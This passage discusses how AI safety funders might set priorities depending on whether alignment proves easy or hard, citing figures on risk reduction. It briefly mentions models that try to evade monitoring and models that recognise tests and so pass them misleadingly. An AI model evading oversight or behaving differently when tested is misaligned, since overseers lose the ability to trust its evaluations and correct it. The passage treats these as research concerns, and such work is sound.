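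In Gan's results, the benefit of extra safety research also depends on the initial risk. The research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14% in one case, and the same approach lowers it from 75% to 51% in another. The second reduction is proportionally smaller, but it removes 24 percentage points of risk instead of 11.

If alignment is easy, most of the remaining harm will come from other sources, such as concentrated power and misuse of open-weight models. A funder could then move money from alignment research towards public defences and stronger institutions. If alignment is hard, the priorities would include new training methods, limits on what agents can access, and monitoring that works even when a model tries to evade it. Slowing AI development might also become worthwhile, because it would give researchers more time to find techniques that work.

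Tests that a model can't recognise would be valuable in both cases, because they would help a funder find out which is true. Until such tests exist, it is risky to cut alignment research based on good results from today's tests.
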